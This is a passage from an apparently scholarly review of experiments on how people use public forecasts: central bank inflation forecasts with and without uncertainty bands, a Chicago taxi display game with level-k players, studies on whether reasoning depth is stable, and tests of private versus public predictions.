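An example shows why people in such a group would want to agree. All amounts are in hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose a demand shock of 100 hits the economy, and 57% of it persists into the next period. The bank forecasts inflation of 14 in the next period and 8 in the one after. If the group adopts these forecasts, and the bank's updated ones a period later, inflation is 25 now and 14 in the next period, as the bank forecast, unless a new shock arrives. But if the group expects 50 in both periods and keeps expecting it, inflation is 56 now and about 53 in the next period. A participant who used the bank's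 forecast would miss by 39, while one who agreed with the group would miss by 3. A participant gains from following the bank only if most of the others follow it too, which makes this a matching game.

The bare forecast had a large effect on the pattern of people's answers, and perhaps on how they reasoned. Rholes and Petersen compared each person's forecasts with six rules, such as repeating the last inflation figure or extending the recent trend, and recorded which rule came closest. In the first run, the rational rule was closest for 86% of group members who saw the bare forecast and 57% of those who saw the band. Without a forecast, it was closest for about 14%. But the rational rule gives the same numbers as the bank's forecast, so people could appear rational by copying it. The closest rule was also not necessarily a close match, as the share of near-exact matches in the table suggests.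 In groups, the band reduced the number of people classified as rational only in the first run.

The table gives averages for the groups over both runs, in hundredths of a percentage point unless marked otherwise.

| | No forecast | Point forecast | Point forecast with band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss, one period ahead | 36 | 31 | 34 |
| Average miss, two periods ahead | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Disagreement, one period ahead | 32 | 17 | 21 |
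| Disagreement, two periods ahead | 31 | 16 | 21 |
| Miss that people expected, one period ahead | 27 | 17 | 30 |
| Miss that people expected, two periods ahead | 32 | 21 | 35 |
| One-period forecasts within 5 of the bank's | 15% | 41% | 34% |
| Standard deviation of inflation | 43 | 38 | 40 |

Disagreement here means the standard deviation of the forecasts within a group. The bare forecast cut disagreement roughly in half, although the 95% interval for the reduction is wide (1 to 29 for forecasts one period ahead). It also reduced misses two periods ahead by about 8, with an interval of 1 to 14.

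The band's effects are much smaller and less certain. Compared with the bare forecast, the band increased the average miss by about 3 at both horizons, with intervals from roughly 0 to 6. Disagreement rose by 4 one period ahead (−1 to 10) and by 6 two periods ahead (−0.5 to 12). Rholes and Petersen treat most of these differences as significant, but only by a looser standard than the usual 5%. The evidence is better that the band reduced credibility, which they measure by how often people's forecasts fell within 5 of the bank's. The band lowered this by about 7 percentage points at both horizons, and the estimate for two periods ahead is clearly different from zero.

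They also tried a more generous measure, which counted any forecast inside the band as trust in the bank. By that measure, 99% of the group forecasts in the band condition were credible, but the share was almost as high in the other two conditions.

None of this made inflation measurably more stable. Its standard deviation was lowest with the bare forecast, but no difference between conditions was statistically reliable. With six groups in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, central banks publish forecasts in large part to stabilize inflation, so better agreement among forecasters is at best half of the benefit.

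The band's clearest effect was to raise the error people expected in their own forecasts, by 13 hundredths of a point one period ahead (7 to 19) and by 14 two periods ahead (7 to 21). Rholes and Petersen count this extra doubt against the band, but their own averages suggest it was justified. People who saw the bare forecast expected to miss by 17 and missed by 31, while those who saw the band expected to miss by 30 and missed by 34. Those who saw the band were therefore about 3 hundredths of a point less accurate, but they judged their own accuracy far better. The payments rewarded stating a small expected error, so participants may have stated less doubt than they felt, but the payments were the same in every condition.

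Rholes and Petersen say that even people who saw the band were much too confident, and that a rational person would have expected to miss by 113. But 113 is the standard deviation of new demand shocks, and only about a quarter of a demand shock passes into inflation in this economy.

### The same forecast without other players

The other 119 participants each had an economy to themselves. The equation was the same, but their own forecasts replaced the group's median, so they had nobody to coordinate with. They still had a reason to use the bank's forecast, because it saved them from working out a rational forecast on their own. If people in groups use it more, that might be because they want to match each other.

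Rholes and Petersen found that forecasts were less credible among people who played alone, and concluded that forecasts work primarily as a coordination device. The comparison of rules supports this conclusion. Without a forecast, between 10% and 20% of participants were closest to the rational rule, whether they played in groups or alone. With the bare forecast, the share rose to roughly 80% among group members and 48% among lone players. Lone players also made larger errors in predicting two periods ahead in all three conditions.

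Their direct measure of credibility fits this conclusion less well. These are their estimates of how often a forecast for the next period fell within 5 hundredths of a point of the bank's:

| | No forecast | Point forecast | Point forecast with band |
|---|---|---|---|
| In groups | 15% | 41% | 34% |
| Alone | 11% | 38% | 25% |

The bare forecast raised the share by about 27 percentage points in both settings. Groups were about 4 points ahead even when the screen showed no forecast to coordinate on, because their forecasts happened to be closer to what the bank would have shown. The similar gap with the bare forecast is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

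The results for the band fit the argument even less well. If the band worked by making people doubt that others would follow the forecast, it should have reduced the share more in groups. Instead, it cut the share by 7 points in groups and by 13 points among people with no others to consider. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be equal or even reversed, but the experiment gives no sign of the mechanism that the strongest version of the argument depends on. The belief-updating model, in which people trust a vaguer forecast less, would explain the drop in both settings.

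There may be another reason the bare forecast led more group members than lone players to forecast rationally. Rholes and Petersen suggest that lone players who ignored the bank at first saw inflation depart from its forecast, because their own forecasts were driving inflation, and then lost faith in the bank. In a group of seven, one person's wild guess hardly affects the median. The bank's forecast therefore stays roughly accurate as long as most people forecast close to it, and anyone who strays can see that it was accurate. This would help groups even if nobody thought about what the others were going to do.

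For a similar reason, we can conclude little from the higher disagreement among lone players, which was about four times that within groups when both saw the bare forecast. Members of a group watched the same inflation figures, while each lone player watched a different economy and so had a different history to extrapolate from.

An experiment could test the coordination account more directly by asking participants what they think the others will forecast, with and without the band. It could also show everyone the same forecast but tell only some of them that the rest of their group can see it. If people use the forecast mainly to coordinate, those who are told should follow it more, and a band should lower their estimate of how many others will follow it.

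### When people coordinate on a bad forecast

The bank in this experiment had an advantage that few real forecasters have. It knew the equations of the economy, and it assumed that people would forecast rationally, which they did if they copied its forecast. Apart from new shocks, its forecast therefore came true when people followed it, which makes it a visualization equilibrium in Kayongo and colleagues' sense. When a forecast is poor, people who agree on it might do worse than people who disagree.

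Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen show that this can happen. Their 168 students, in 24 groups of seven, forecast in a similar economy. For some groups, the bank based its forecast partly on the previous period's inflation, as people tend to do on their own. This forecast looked realistic but was wrong even if everyone followed it. Participants still adopted it in about 45% of their inflation forecasts. The typical error was 0.49 points in the first run and 0.46 in the second, compared with 0.29 in groups that saw no forecast. Inflation was about 2.3 times as variable as it would have been with rational forecasters, compared with about 1.4 times with no forecast and close to 1 with a well-founded one.

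Some participants who recognized that the forecast was poor made the problem worse. They realized that people who followed it would push inflation further from its target, so their best response was to forecast an even larger movement. When enough of them did so, inflation moved even further from the target.

Supporters of a single number can reasonably reply that every forecast in that experiment, including the poor one, had a band around it. People still followed the poor forecast, and it made them worse off. On this view, the remedy for a bad forecast is to improve or withdraw it, because people will follow it even with a band. This argument is limited because Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen did not test the poor forecast without a band, which might have done even more harm.

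Participants became less likely to use the forecast when its recent misses were larger, so to some extent people do notice a poor forecast and abandon it. But misses in the second run were almost as large as in the first, so this was not much of a safeguard over 60 periods. A bank that relies on people to notice its mistakes also risks losing their trust. McMahon and colleagues found that a fan chart can protect that trust after some kinds of miss.

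The advantage of showing a single number may also change over time. Petersen and Rholes finished their original sessions in January 2020, repeated the experiment after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and compared the results in *Macroeconomic expectations, central bank communication, and background uncertainty* (2022). Participants had become less tolerant of overly precise forecasts, and forecasts that showed uncertainty had become more effective. The central bank's errors also put people off more than before if its forecast had been precise, but not if it had shown its uncertainty. Moving the sessions online also changed how people used the forecasts, so the researchers later ran the experiment both online and in person.

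A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. According to Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026), the economists Lakdawala, Seo and Shim argue that precise guidance from the US central bank produces stronger reactions, and that whether these reactions steady the economy depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. If they are right, no single level of precision is best for every forecast.

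*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, found that in 2025 almost 75% of a sample of 25 central banks published fan charts, which show a range around the main forecast. It also gives supporters of a single number a practical argument. Banks usually base the width of the fan on their past errors, so a few extraordinary years, such as those of the pandemic, can leave it very wide. Readers may then lose sight of the main forecast or conclude that the bank can't forecast at all.

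The same article describes a situation that suits neither a single number nor a fan chart. In 2020 the economy's path depended heavily on whether a vaccine would arrive soon. A forecast halfway between the two possibilities describes an outcome that few people expect. People could still coordinate on that number, but they would be preparing for the wrong economy whether or not a vaccine arrived soon.

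All of these group experiments were matching games. In an avoiding game, such as the drivers' choice between districts, a number shown without its uncertainty may still help people guess where the others will go. But the more certain a driver is that everyone else will follow the number, the more reason that driver has to go somewhere else.

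## The case that the right display depends on how far the user thinks ahead

A level-1 driver only has to find the district with the highest number on the screen, while a level-2 driver has to work out how many other drivers will go there and which district they will leave short of taxis.

These two drivers may need different displays. A level-1 driver may do well with any clear forecast. A level-2 driver may gain more from seeing how far past forecasts missed, because those misses contain information about how other people react. If so, a company that shows all its users the same display has to decide which group to help, and helping one group changes the outcome for the other.

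In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the main evidence, an online experiment with 1,573 valid responses and a preregistered analysis plan.

### A taxi game built from Chicago trips

Participants played taxi drivers who decided, at 9 on a weekday morning, whether to look for their next passenger in the West, North or East district of central Chicago. The researchers used 2.1 million real taxi trips from 2014 and 2015 to make the payoffs realistic, and kept only weekdays without unusual weather or special events.

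The trip records showed where drivers found passengers but not where they searched without finding one, so the researchers had to estimate the unsuccessful searches. If a driver had no trip at 9, they assumed the driver had searched where that driver had most often picked up a passenger, over the previous ten days, after a drop-off in the same place. They then fitted a model that predicts the number of pickups in a district from the number of taxis searching it. More taxis produce more pickups in total, but each driver is less likely to get one. The payoffs therefore depend partly on a guess about where unsuccessful drivers searched. All participants faced the same model, though, so the guess is unlikely to explain differences between displays.

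Each of the 15 rounds used one historical weekday with about 600 drivers or more. The researchers simulated that day's morning 1,000 times, drawing each driver's destination from the driver's past habits. This gave a forecast of how many taxis would search each district and how likely a taxi there was to find a passenger. The simulated drivers had not seen a display, so the forecast described how level-0 drivers would behave.

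The screen showed this forecast as a diagram with a line to each district. A thicker line meant more taxis, and a label gave the chance of a pickup. The static display showed averages over the 1,000 simulations. The animated display showed the simulations one after another, five per second. A full loop lasted 200 seconds, so watching it through in every round would have taken 50 minutes. Half of the participants finished the study in about 18 minutes or less, so most people made their choices after seeing only a fraction of the simulations.

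In each round, participants chose a district and guessed how many other drivers would search each district. They received $2 for taking part and $0.20 for every passenger they found. After each round, those with own-result feedback learned only whether they had found a passenger. Those with full feedback also saw the forecast, the outcome and their own guess side by side, with colors marking what they had overestimated or underestimated. The two displays and two kinds of feedback combined into four versions of the screen, and each participant used one version throughout.

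### Telling people what to believe about the others

An experimenter can't see how far ahead a participant thinks, so Zhang and colleagues tried to assign it. They told level-1 participants that none of the other drivers would consult the display, and level-2 participants that 60% of the others would and that each of those drivers "falsely assumes they are the only person using the display."

Participants then played against the crowd they had been told to expect. Level-1s competed only with the drivers in the taxi records, so the forecast was a good guide for them. Level-2s competed with a mixture of those drivers and real level-1 participants. A level-2's score depended on what the level-1s had done in the same round, so all the level-1s had to finish before the level-2s began.

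As a result, nobody played against a crowd that contained all three levels. The researchers simulated that crowd afterwards by sampling recorded choices, 30% from level 0, 40% from level 1 and 30% from level 2, and used it to measure social welfare and distribution shift.

They repeated the experiment twice, with one change each time. The main experiment had 480 level-1s and 361 level-2s. In one repeat, 240 level-1s and 181 level-2s saw the rounds in a different order. For the other, they recruited 311 new level-2s, told them that 80% of the other drivers were level-1s, and reused level-1 choices from the main experiment. The simulated crowd in that repeat had more level-2s, with proportions of 15%, 35% and 50%.

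### How well individuals chose

A best response here meant choosing the district with the highest chance of a passenger, given the crowd the participant had been told to expect. These are the rates in the main experiment, with 95% intervals:

| | Level-1s | Level-2s |
|---|---|---|
| Static display | 84% (71 to 93) | 61% (25 to 91) |
| Animated display | 80% (66 to 91) | 40% (18 to 80) |
| Own-result feedback | 83% (70 to 93) | 40% (19 to 85) |
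| Full feedback | 80% (67 to 92) | 59% (26 to 90) |

The level-1 participants only had to find the highest number on the screen, and most did so whichever version they used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the uncertainty or the full outcome may have led a few to second-guess a correct reading. That is possible, but a label that changes five times a second is also harder to read, and gaps of 3 or 4 points between versions could easily be due to chance.

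For level-2s, East was a best response in every round. West usually had the highest number on the screen, so the level-1s went there and left East with too few taxis. Level-2s who had the animated display, or only their own results, did little better on average than if they had picked a district at random, which would have been right about a third of the time. Some of them may still have understood the game, because those who followed the screen to West scored close to zero and would have pulled the average down.

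The static display had a 21-point advantage among level-2s, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. The overlap doesn't prove that the display made no difference, because the intervals cover all 15 rounds and are wider because some level-2s improved a lot as they played. An interval for the gap between displays would be a better test, but the article gives one only for pickups. Scored against the simulated crowd of all three levels, level-2s with the static display found passengers 0.8 percentage points more often than those with the animated one (−6.9 to 8.6). Full feedback raised level-2s' rate by 3.4 points (−3 to 10.4).

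So a 21-point difference in best responses amounted to less than one point in passengers found. One reason is that a driver in the wrong district may still find a passenger. Another is that the crowd that produced these pickups included other level-2s, many of whom had also chosen East, so the choice that counted as correct was worth less than it had been in the game.

The results are much clearer for how well level-2s anticipated the others. Error here is the average distance that the drivers in a participant's guess would have to move to match the outcome. Full feedback cut this error from 27.3 (23.8 to 32.2) to 19 (16.9 to 21), a drop of about 30%. These intervals don't overlap, and both repeats also showed a strong effect of feedback. Whether the display was static or animated made no clear difference to this error. For level-1s, the error was only about 3 or 4 in all versions, because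 the screen had already shown them almost the right answer.

What the level-2s had learned is less clear. The researchers deliberately chose similar weekdays, so the crowd did roughly the same thing each time. A participant with full feedback could do well by entering the last outcome as the next guess and going East again, without thinking about anyone's reasoning. Real drivers learn partly this way, and it helps them. But East never became the wrong choice in the experiment, so we can't tell whether these participants would have noticed if it had.

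The repeats give some reason for caution about learning. When the rounds came in a different order, level-2s' errors in anticipating others grew over time, although people with full feedback still did better. Level-2s who had both the animated display and own-result feedback may have stopped improving. Those who were told that 80% of the others were level-1s chose the best response more often but made larger errors in their guesses, perhaps because it is easier to see that West will be overcrowded than to say how many taxis will be in North.

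### How better choices could serve fewer passengers

Zhang and colleagues measured social welfare as the number of pickups divided by the maximum the same drivers could have achieved. Welfare was slightly lower with full feedback, at 87% of the maximum (82 to 91), than with own-result feedback, at 90% (86 to 94). They don't say which experiment these figures come from. Welfare stayed between 83% and 89% in the main experiment and the reordered one, so the figures probably come from the repeat with more level-2s.

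The distribution shift was also smaller with full feedback. In the main experiment, the distance between the displayed numbers of taxis and those in the simulated crowd was 3.9 (2.4 to 6.3) with full feedback and 5.7 (2.6 to 14.1) with own-result feedback. The difference between displays was smaller, with a distance of 4.4 for the static display and 4.7 for the animated one.

A crowd of drivers can come closer to the forecast while serving fewer passengers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 drivers are searching for 80 passengers, and every passenger in a district finds a taxi if there are enough taxis there.

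| | Passengers | Taxis in the forecast | Taxis, own-result feedback | Taxis, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 30 | 32 | 56 | 52 |
| East | 30 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| North | 20 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Passengers served | | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| Taxis out of place compared with the forecast | | 0 | 24 | 20 |

The screen shows a 94% chance of finding a passenger in West, 75% in East and 71% in North. The level-1s therefore go to West and overcrowd it. With own-result feedback, some level-2s realize that East will have room, while others follow the screen to West or try North. With full feedback, more level-2s choose East. The number of taxis there rises from 28 to 36, which is closer to the forecast of 40, so the forecast looks more accurate. But East had only two unserved passengers, so the eight extra taxis pick up only two more. North loses four taxis, and four more passengers there go unserved.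 A driver who moved from East to North would now be certain of a passenger, but neither the level-1s nor the level-2s think of going there.

Zhang and colleagues give essentially this explanation, but the example shows that it depends on where East's extra taxis come from. If all eight had left West and none had left North, the crowd would have served 76 passengers, two more than before. Better choices by level-2 drivers lower the total only if those drivers would otherwise have happened to spread out in a way that served more people. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of full feedback mainly as a move from West to East, which alone could well have raised welfare.

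Their pickup figures are also hard to reconcile with a fall in the total. With full feedback, level-1s found passengers 1.7 percentage points more often (−4 to 7) and level-2s 3.4 points more often. If both groups gained that much, the total could fall only if the level-0s' pickup rate dropped by about 6 points in the crowd with the 30-40-30 mix, and by about 15 points in the crowd with more level-2s. This could happen, since level-0s who habitually go to East would find it busier. But the ranges for both gains include zero, so the simplest reading is that the experiment could not measure any effect on welfare precisely.

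The order of play may also have made the crowding worse than it would be in reality. Level-2s never competed with other level-2s, and their feedback left out other level-2s' choices, so their screens showed plenty of room in East however many of them went there. In a live game, full feedback would have shown East filling up and North emptying, and some drivers would presumably have moved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much people's behavior would have changed with feedback from the true mixture of players, and suggest experiments in which everyone plays at once.

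Full feedback may also lose its advantage in distribution shift over time. In the main experiment, the shift stayed about the same over the rounds with full feedback and fell with own-result feedback, until all four versions of the screen had similar shifts. In the repeat with more level-2s, the shift grew over time in every version except the static display with full feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a smaller shift makes the display look more accurate afterwards, so people trust it and rely on it more. They measured neither trust nor reliance. The smaller shift could not have affected the participants' trust, because it came from a simulated crowd that no participant saw. The level-2s with full feedback saw a forecast that was badly wrong about West in round after round. They might have lost faith in it or valued it as a reliable sign of where not to go. To find out, the researchers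 suggest that later studies ask people how much they would pay to keep using the display.

### The uncertainty that the animation left out

Kayongo and colleagues speculated that animation makes it harder for people to predict how others will react to a display. Zhang and colleagues consider their result for level-2 users weak evidence for this. It is even weaker evidence about uncertainty displays in general, because the animation showed how much a crowd's behavior varies when nobody in it has seen the display.

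The variation shown in the animation had little to do with a level-2's problem, as a rough calculation shows. If all 598 drivers in the experiment's smallest round were level-0s, each with a one-in-three chance of choosing West, the share in West would usually stay between about 30% and 37% from one simulated morning to the next. If 60% of the drivers were instead level-1s who all went to West, the share there would jump to 73%, about twice as high as anything in the animation. Even a level-2 who watched every frame carefully would have learned only about the small error from chance variation, not the much larger one from level-1s' choices.

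The experiment therefore can't rule out that a better-chosen display of uncertainty would help level-2s. The display's frames could show what happens if 40%, 60% or 80% of the other drivers follow the forecast. Level-2s would then see that West looks bad in nearly all the frames. But level-1s who saw the same display might leave West too, which would change the outcome again.

Some participants also did not adopt the beliefs they had been given. The researchers read a sample of participants' optional comments about their strategy. Of 84 usable comments from level-1s, 4 showed a misunderstanding of the display or the game. Of 83 from level-2s, 13 came from people who acted like level-1s or guessed. The true rates may be higher if confused participants were less likely to leave a usable comment. The real crowd was therefore less sophisticated than the researchers intended. Some of the benefit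 of full feedback for level-2s may have come from people who belatedly understood their instructions.

### Whether real users have a level

The taxi experiment gave each participant one level for all 15 rounds. A designer who wants to match displays to users would need to know whether real people also stay at one level. Several recent studies have looked for stable levels, and their results differ between crowds and individuals.

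The largest of these studies supports a simple model of the crowd's choices. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 different games in which two players each choose between two options, with no feedback between games. The researchers compared how well theories predicted the share of people who chose each option, on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same choices scores 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model in which everyone is a level-1 player who dislikes risk and makes some mistakes scored 82%.

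Mistakes in these models follow a formula. If option A is expected to pay g more than option B, the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−s × g)),

where s is how sensitive the person is to the difference. With a gain of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.1, people choose the better option 73% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.3, they do so 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the model improved greatly when they let this sensitivity vary from game to game. A model in which everybody is a level-2, but in which people's own errors and the errors they expect from others depend on the game, scored 96%. Letting the mix of levels vary between games as well raised the score only to 97%.

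People's depth of thinking may therefore matter less than how hard it is to find the best response in a particular game. The researchers built an index of this difficulty from features such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires. In a follow-up with 1,008 people and 500 new games, players took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that were harder by this index. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24, so the index leaves most of the variation unexplained.

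This suggests another reading of the taxi results. If level-2s really did better with the static display, they may have thought no further ahead but made fewer errors, because they could compare the districts without watching numbers change. A designer could then help people with a simpler screen without knowing their level. But two-option games played once against a stranger are very different from a repeated choice among hundreds of taxis. Zhu and colleagues also studied differences between games, not between people, so a good fit for the average player doesn't show that any one person is consistently a level-2.

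Studies that follow individuals find much less consistency. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, had people play five classes of game and concluded that their depth of reasoning was "pervasively inconsistent". In an earlier version of the paper, which explains the method more clearly, each class contained four games that differed only in one or both players' payoffs. In three of the classes, a level-1 player should respond to changes in their own payoffs but not in their opponent's, and a level-2 player should do the reverse. Only about 20% of people clearly matched one of these patterns in any one of the three classes, and almost nobody matched the same pattern in all three.

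The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed for mistakes, in case random errors had made people who stayed at one level look as if they switched. The model classified 89% of participants as types who switch between levels. About half of these switched from one game to the next, and the others switched only between classes of games. Yet the model still predicted the overall pattern of choices well in a class of games left out of the fitting. The share of people at each level stayed fairly stable even though individuals kept switching.

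Some of this switching may arise because levels are hard to measure. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, 72 students played two very different guessing games and wrote messages to persuade a teammate to accept their choice. Levels inferred from the students' choices alone were uncorrelated between the two games (−0.02). When research assistants inferred the levels from the messages instead, the correlation was about 0.26 or 0.27, which hints at some consistency, although neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The assistants also classified 11 of the 72 students as level-0 in one game and 31 in the other, so the game made a large difference.

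Beliefs about the other players may explain part of the inconsistency. Someone capable of three steps of reasoning may stop after one because they expect the others not to take even one. In Chen, Fong and Lin's *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* (2025), people who knew they were playing against fully rational computers reasoned at higher levels than people playing against other humans, and their levels were relatively stable from game to game.

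This makes assigned beliefs look less artificial. A taxi company can tell its drivers how many others are looking at the same map, even though it can't choose how well they reason. A driver who would otherwise behave like a level-1 might behave like a level-2 after reading that 60% of the others can see it. Everyone in the taxi experiment received such a statement, so the results don't show how people would have behaved without one. A company could test the statement's effect by giving the number to only some drivers.

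On the whole, this evidence makes it hard to justify sorting users into level-1s and level-2s and giving each group its own display, since many people would be in the wrong group by their next decision. It is more reasonable to estimate the mix of levels among all users and design one display for that mix. The estimate would need updating, because the mix can change as people gain experience.

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) saw such a change among 394 students who played 25 repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The students chose a complete strategy before each game, and in the first and last games they also stated which strategies they expected others to use. These answers let the researchers distinguish between students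 who made the same choice for different reasons. By the last game, more students looked like level-2s and fewer like level-1s. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be level-2s.

A similar change would matter in the two-location game, in which the screen forecasts that 10% of people will choose A. Suppose that 30% of the crowd are level-0s and the rest are level-1s. Then 73% go to A, and the average payoff is 30.4. If experience turns some of the level-1s into level-2s, the crowd becomes the 30-40-30 mix described earlier, with 43% at A and an average payoff of 37.8. If half of the remaining level-1s also become level-2s, the share at A falls to 23% and the average payoff falls to 33.6. Both changes bring the share at A closer to the forecast, but only the first raises the average payoff.

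## Whether people second-guess a prediction that others can also see

An experimenter can test whether people react to each other, and not only to the forecast, by showing someone the same forecast twice, once privately and once where everybody can see it. Grunberg and Modigliani drew this distinction between private and public predictions in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Only a public prediction can alter the course of events. Someone who follows the forecast when it is private but goes against it when it is public is probably thinking about the other readers.

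Kayongo and colleagues made this comparison in the two-location game, where A pays 40 − 30p and B pays 20 + 60p when a share p of the crowd goes to A. If the share shown on the screen is correct, A pays more when that share is below 2/9 (about 0.22), and B pays more when it is higher.

### The same forecast, private and public

The researchers recruited 606 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They kept the 400 who could say what the decision was about, how many people were making it at once and who could see the forecast. An app can't screen its users like this, so they might choose more erratically than the people in the study.

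Each participant made ten choices in a private block and ten in a public block, and the order of the blocks was random. Participants made the first choice in each block without a forecast. For the other nine, they saw forecasts of the share at A, from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, in random order. In the private block, a participant's score depended on earlier players who had not seen the screen, and the screen showed a representative sample of those players' choices. In the public block, the score depended on 29 other participants who were looking at the same screen. Some participants saw static bars throughout, and others saw an animated outcome display.

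In the private block, the best choice was the location favored on the screen. Between 25% and 40% of participants chose the other one, depending on the share displayed. In the public block, choices were closer to an even split.

Kayongo and colleagues measured these changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5. Making the forecast public multiplied the odds of choosing the favored location by 0.67, which turns 1.5 into 1, or a 50% chance. The actual fall was about half as large as the article suggests when it describes people as "only two thirds as likely" to choose the favored location, which would mean a fall from 60% to 40%.

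The 60% is itself easy to misread, because it isn't an average over the experiment. It is the model's starting point, which describes a typical participant who has a private forecast, sees static bars and is looking at a screen that favors A by almost nothing. The model's other coefficients give the chances for other situations:

| Chance of choosing the favored location | Screen favors A | Screen favors B |
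|---|---|---|
| Private, static bars | 60% | 76% |
| Public, static bars | 50% | 68% |
| Private, animated bars | 52% | 70% |
| Public, animated bars | 45% | 63% |

All of these apply when the two locations pay nearly the same. Each extra point of difference raised the odds by only about 2%.

In the private block, where following the screen was always right, animation multiplied the odds of following it by 0.71, an effect unrelated to other readers. Kayongo and colleagues had also expected animation to make other people's reactions harder to predict, so that going public would change animated viewers' choices less. The estimate is in that direction, since going public multiplied their odds by 0.75, compared with 0.67 without animation. But the difference, 0.12 on the model's logarithmic scale, has an interval from −0.09 to 0.33, so animation might have removed most of the reaction to other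 readers or slightly increased it. Zhang and colleagues later found an equally uncertain effect of animation among their level-2 drivers.

### What people said they were doing

Participants also described their strategy four times, and 1,163 of the 1,600 answers were informative. These are the shares for the public block, where some people gave more than one strategy:

| Reported strategy | No forecast | Static bars | Animated bars |
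|---|---|---|---|
| Chose what the screen favored | – | 42% | 53% |
| Anticipated reactions to the screen | – | 32% | 24% |
| Anticipated reactions to the payoffs | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| Went by the payoffs alone | 61% | 15% | 15% |
| Chose at random | 11% | 9% | 6% |

Participants who anticipated others did not always second-guess the prediction. One expected most people to pick A and so preferred B, as a level-2 reasoner would. Another saw that B looked better, realized that everyone else could see this too, and chose B anyway.

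A rough calculation can compare these accounts with people's actual choices. Suppose the screen favors B, everyone who anticipated others goes to A, everyone who went by the payoffs goes to B, and those who chose at random split evenly. About 37% of the people with static bars would then be at A. When the screen showed about that figure, the observed share was 34%. For people with animated bars, the same calculation gives about 28% at A, but the observed share was about 35%. Fewer people followed the screen with animated bars than with static ones, even though more said they had. Some may have misread the moving bars or judged by the last few frames they saw.

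An experiment that replaced one player with a robot gives better evidence that doubt about other people can cause second-guessing. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* used a hawk-dove game, in which each of two players does best by being aggressive while the other yields, and both do badly if neither yields. The experimenters privately recommended an action to each player. Following it was a best response as long as the other player followed theirs. People were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing against another person, but followed them when playing against robots that always complied. This was true even when another human received the robot's earnings, so concern about the other player's payoff doesn't explain the difference. The players apparently didn't trust other people to do as recommended.

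### Reasons that have nothing to do with other readers

Many people went against the forecast even when only they could see it, so second-guessing other readers can't explain their choices. One likely reason is that they ignored the forecast and used the payoff table, which listed the payoffs for every possible share at A. Across all of these shares, B earns an average of 50 points and A earns 25, so B looks better to anyone who treats every share as equally likely. Without a forecast, 61% of the answers described reasoning from the payoffs, and 15% still did so with one.

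This would explain why the odds of choosing the favored location were 2.1 times as high when that location was B. It also makes second-guessing hard to measure, because someone who always picks B without using the forecast counts as a follower when the forecast favors B and as a second-guesser when it favors A.

Kayongo and colleagues suggest that other participants were gambling on the less likely result. This isn't absurd when the screen shows 0.20, because random variation in groups of 30 makes B the better choice about 39% of the time. But when the screen shows 0.50, A is better in fewer than 1 group in 1,000, and at least a quarter of participants still went against the screen, as they did at every other displayed share.

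Participants may not have known how bad the gamble was. When the researchers asked how likely their chosen location was to pay more, their answers clustered too close to 50%. The average error was nearly 20 percentage points even for the forecast that people judged most accurately, and it was larger where the right answer was close to 0% or 100%. Participants earned nothing for accurate answers to this question, so they may not have thought hard about them. The error was about 2 points larger when others could also see the forecast, but that difference could easily be chance.

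### Doubting one's own belief

People also act against their own stated beliefs. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024), 55 people chose one of four labeled boxes in each of 24 rounds. They could win €7 if a randomly selected player from an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. Before choosing, they saw a sample of up to 360 earlier choices, and afterwards they estimated how likely the other player was to have chosen each box. The earlier players could not react to this information, so it worked like a private forecast.

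A participant's best response was the box they thought the other player was least likely to have picked. When one box was clearly the least likely, participants chose it 68% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice. Larger samples did not raise this rate overall.

Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which people draw a new estimate each time they need a probability, from a range of values that seem plausible to them, and act as if it were the truth. In the two-location game, B is the better choice when the share at A is above 22%. Suppose a person's estimates of that share are normally distributed around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About a fifth of the draws will fall below 22% and lead that person to choose A, although their average belief favors B. With a standard deviation of 5 points, only about 6% would.

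The model also implies that researchers will overestimate how often people make mistakes. If a choice and a stated belief come from separate draws, and each draw points the wrong way with probability ε, then in a game with two options they agree with probability

ε² + (1 − ε)².

For ε = 0.2 this is 0.68, so someone who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time will seem to contradict their own belief 32% of the time.

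In a second experiment, Wolff and Folli asked 58 people for the same estimates twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information. Forty-three of them changed their minds at least twice in six rounds about which box was least likely. Before the second question, the researchers said they wanted to know whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. In a third experiment, people were somewhat more likely to act on an estimate when they felt surer of it than usual, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty.

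The third experiment had another problem besides doubt. Wolff and Folli had to exclude 30 of its 110 participants because, at least half of the time, these people chose the box they themselves had called most likely. That is the worst possible choice, which suggests that many of them had misunderstood the game.

In *Elusive Beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper, Wolff and Bauer (2018) found that this kind of doubt lowered people's chances of winning when their beliefs were roughly right. They argue that it can help people whose beliefs are wrong, because those who waver will sometimes choose correctly by accident.

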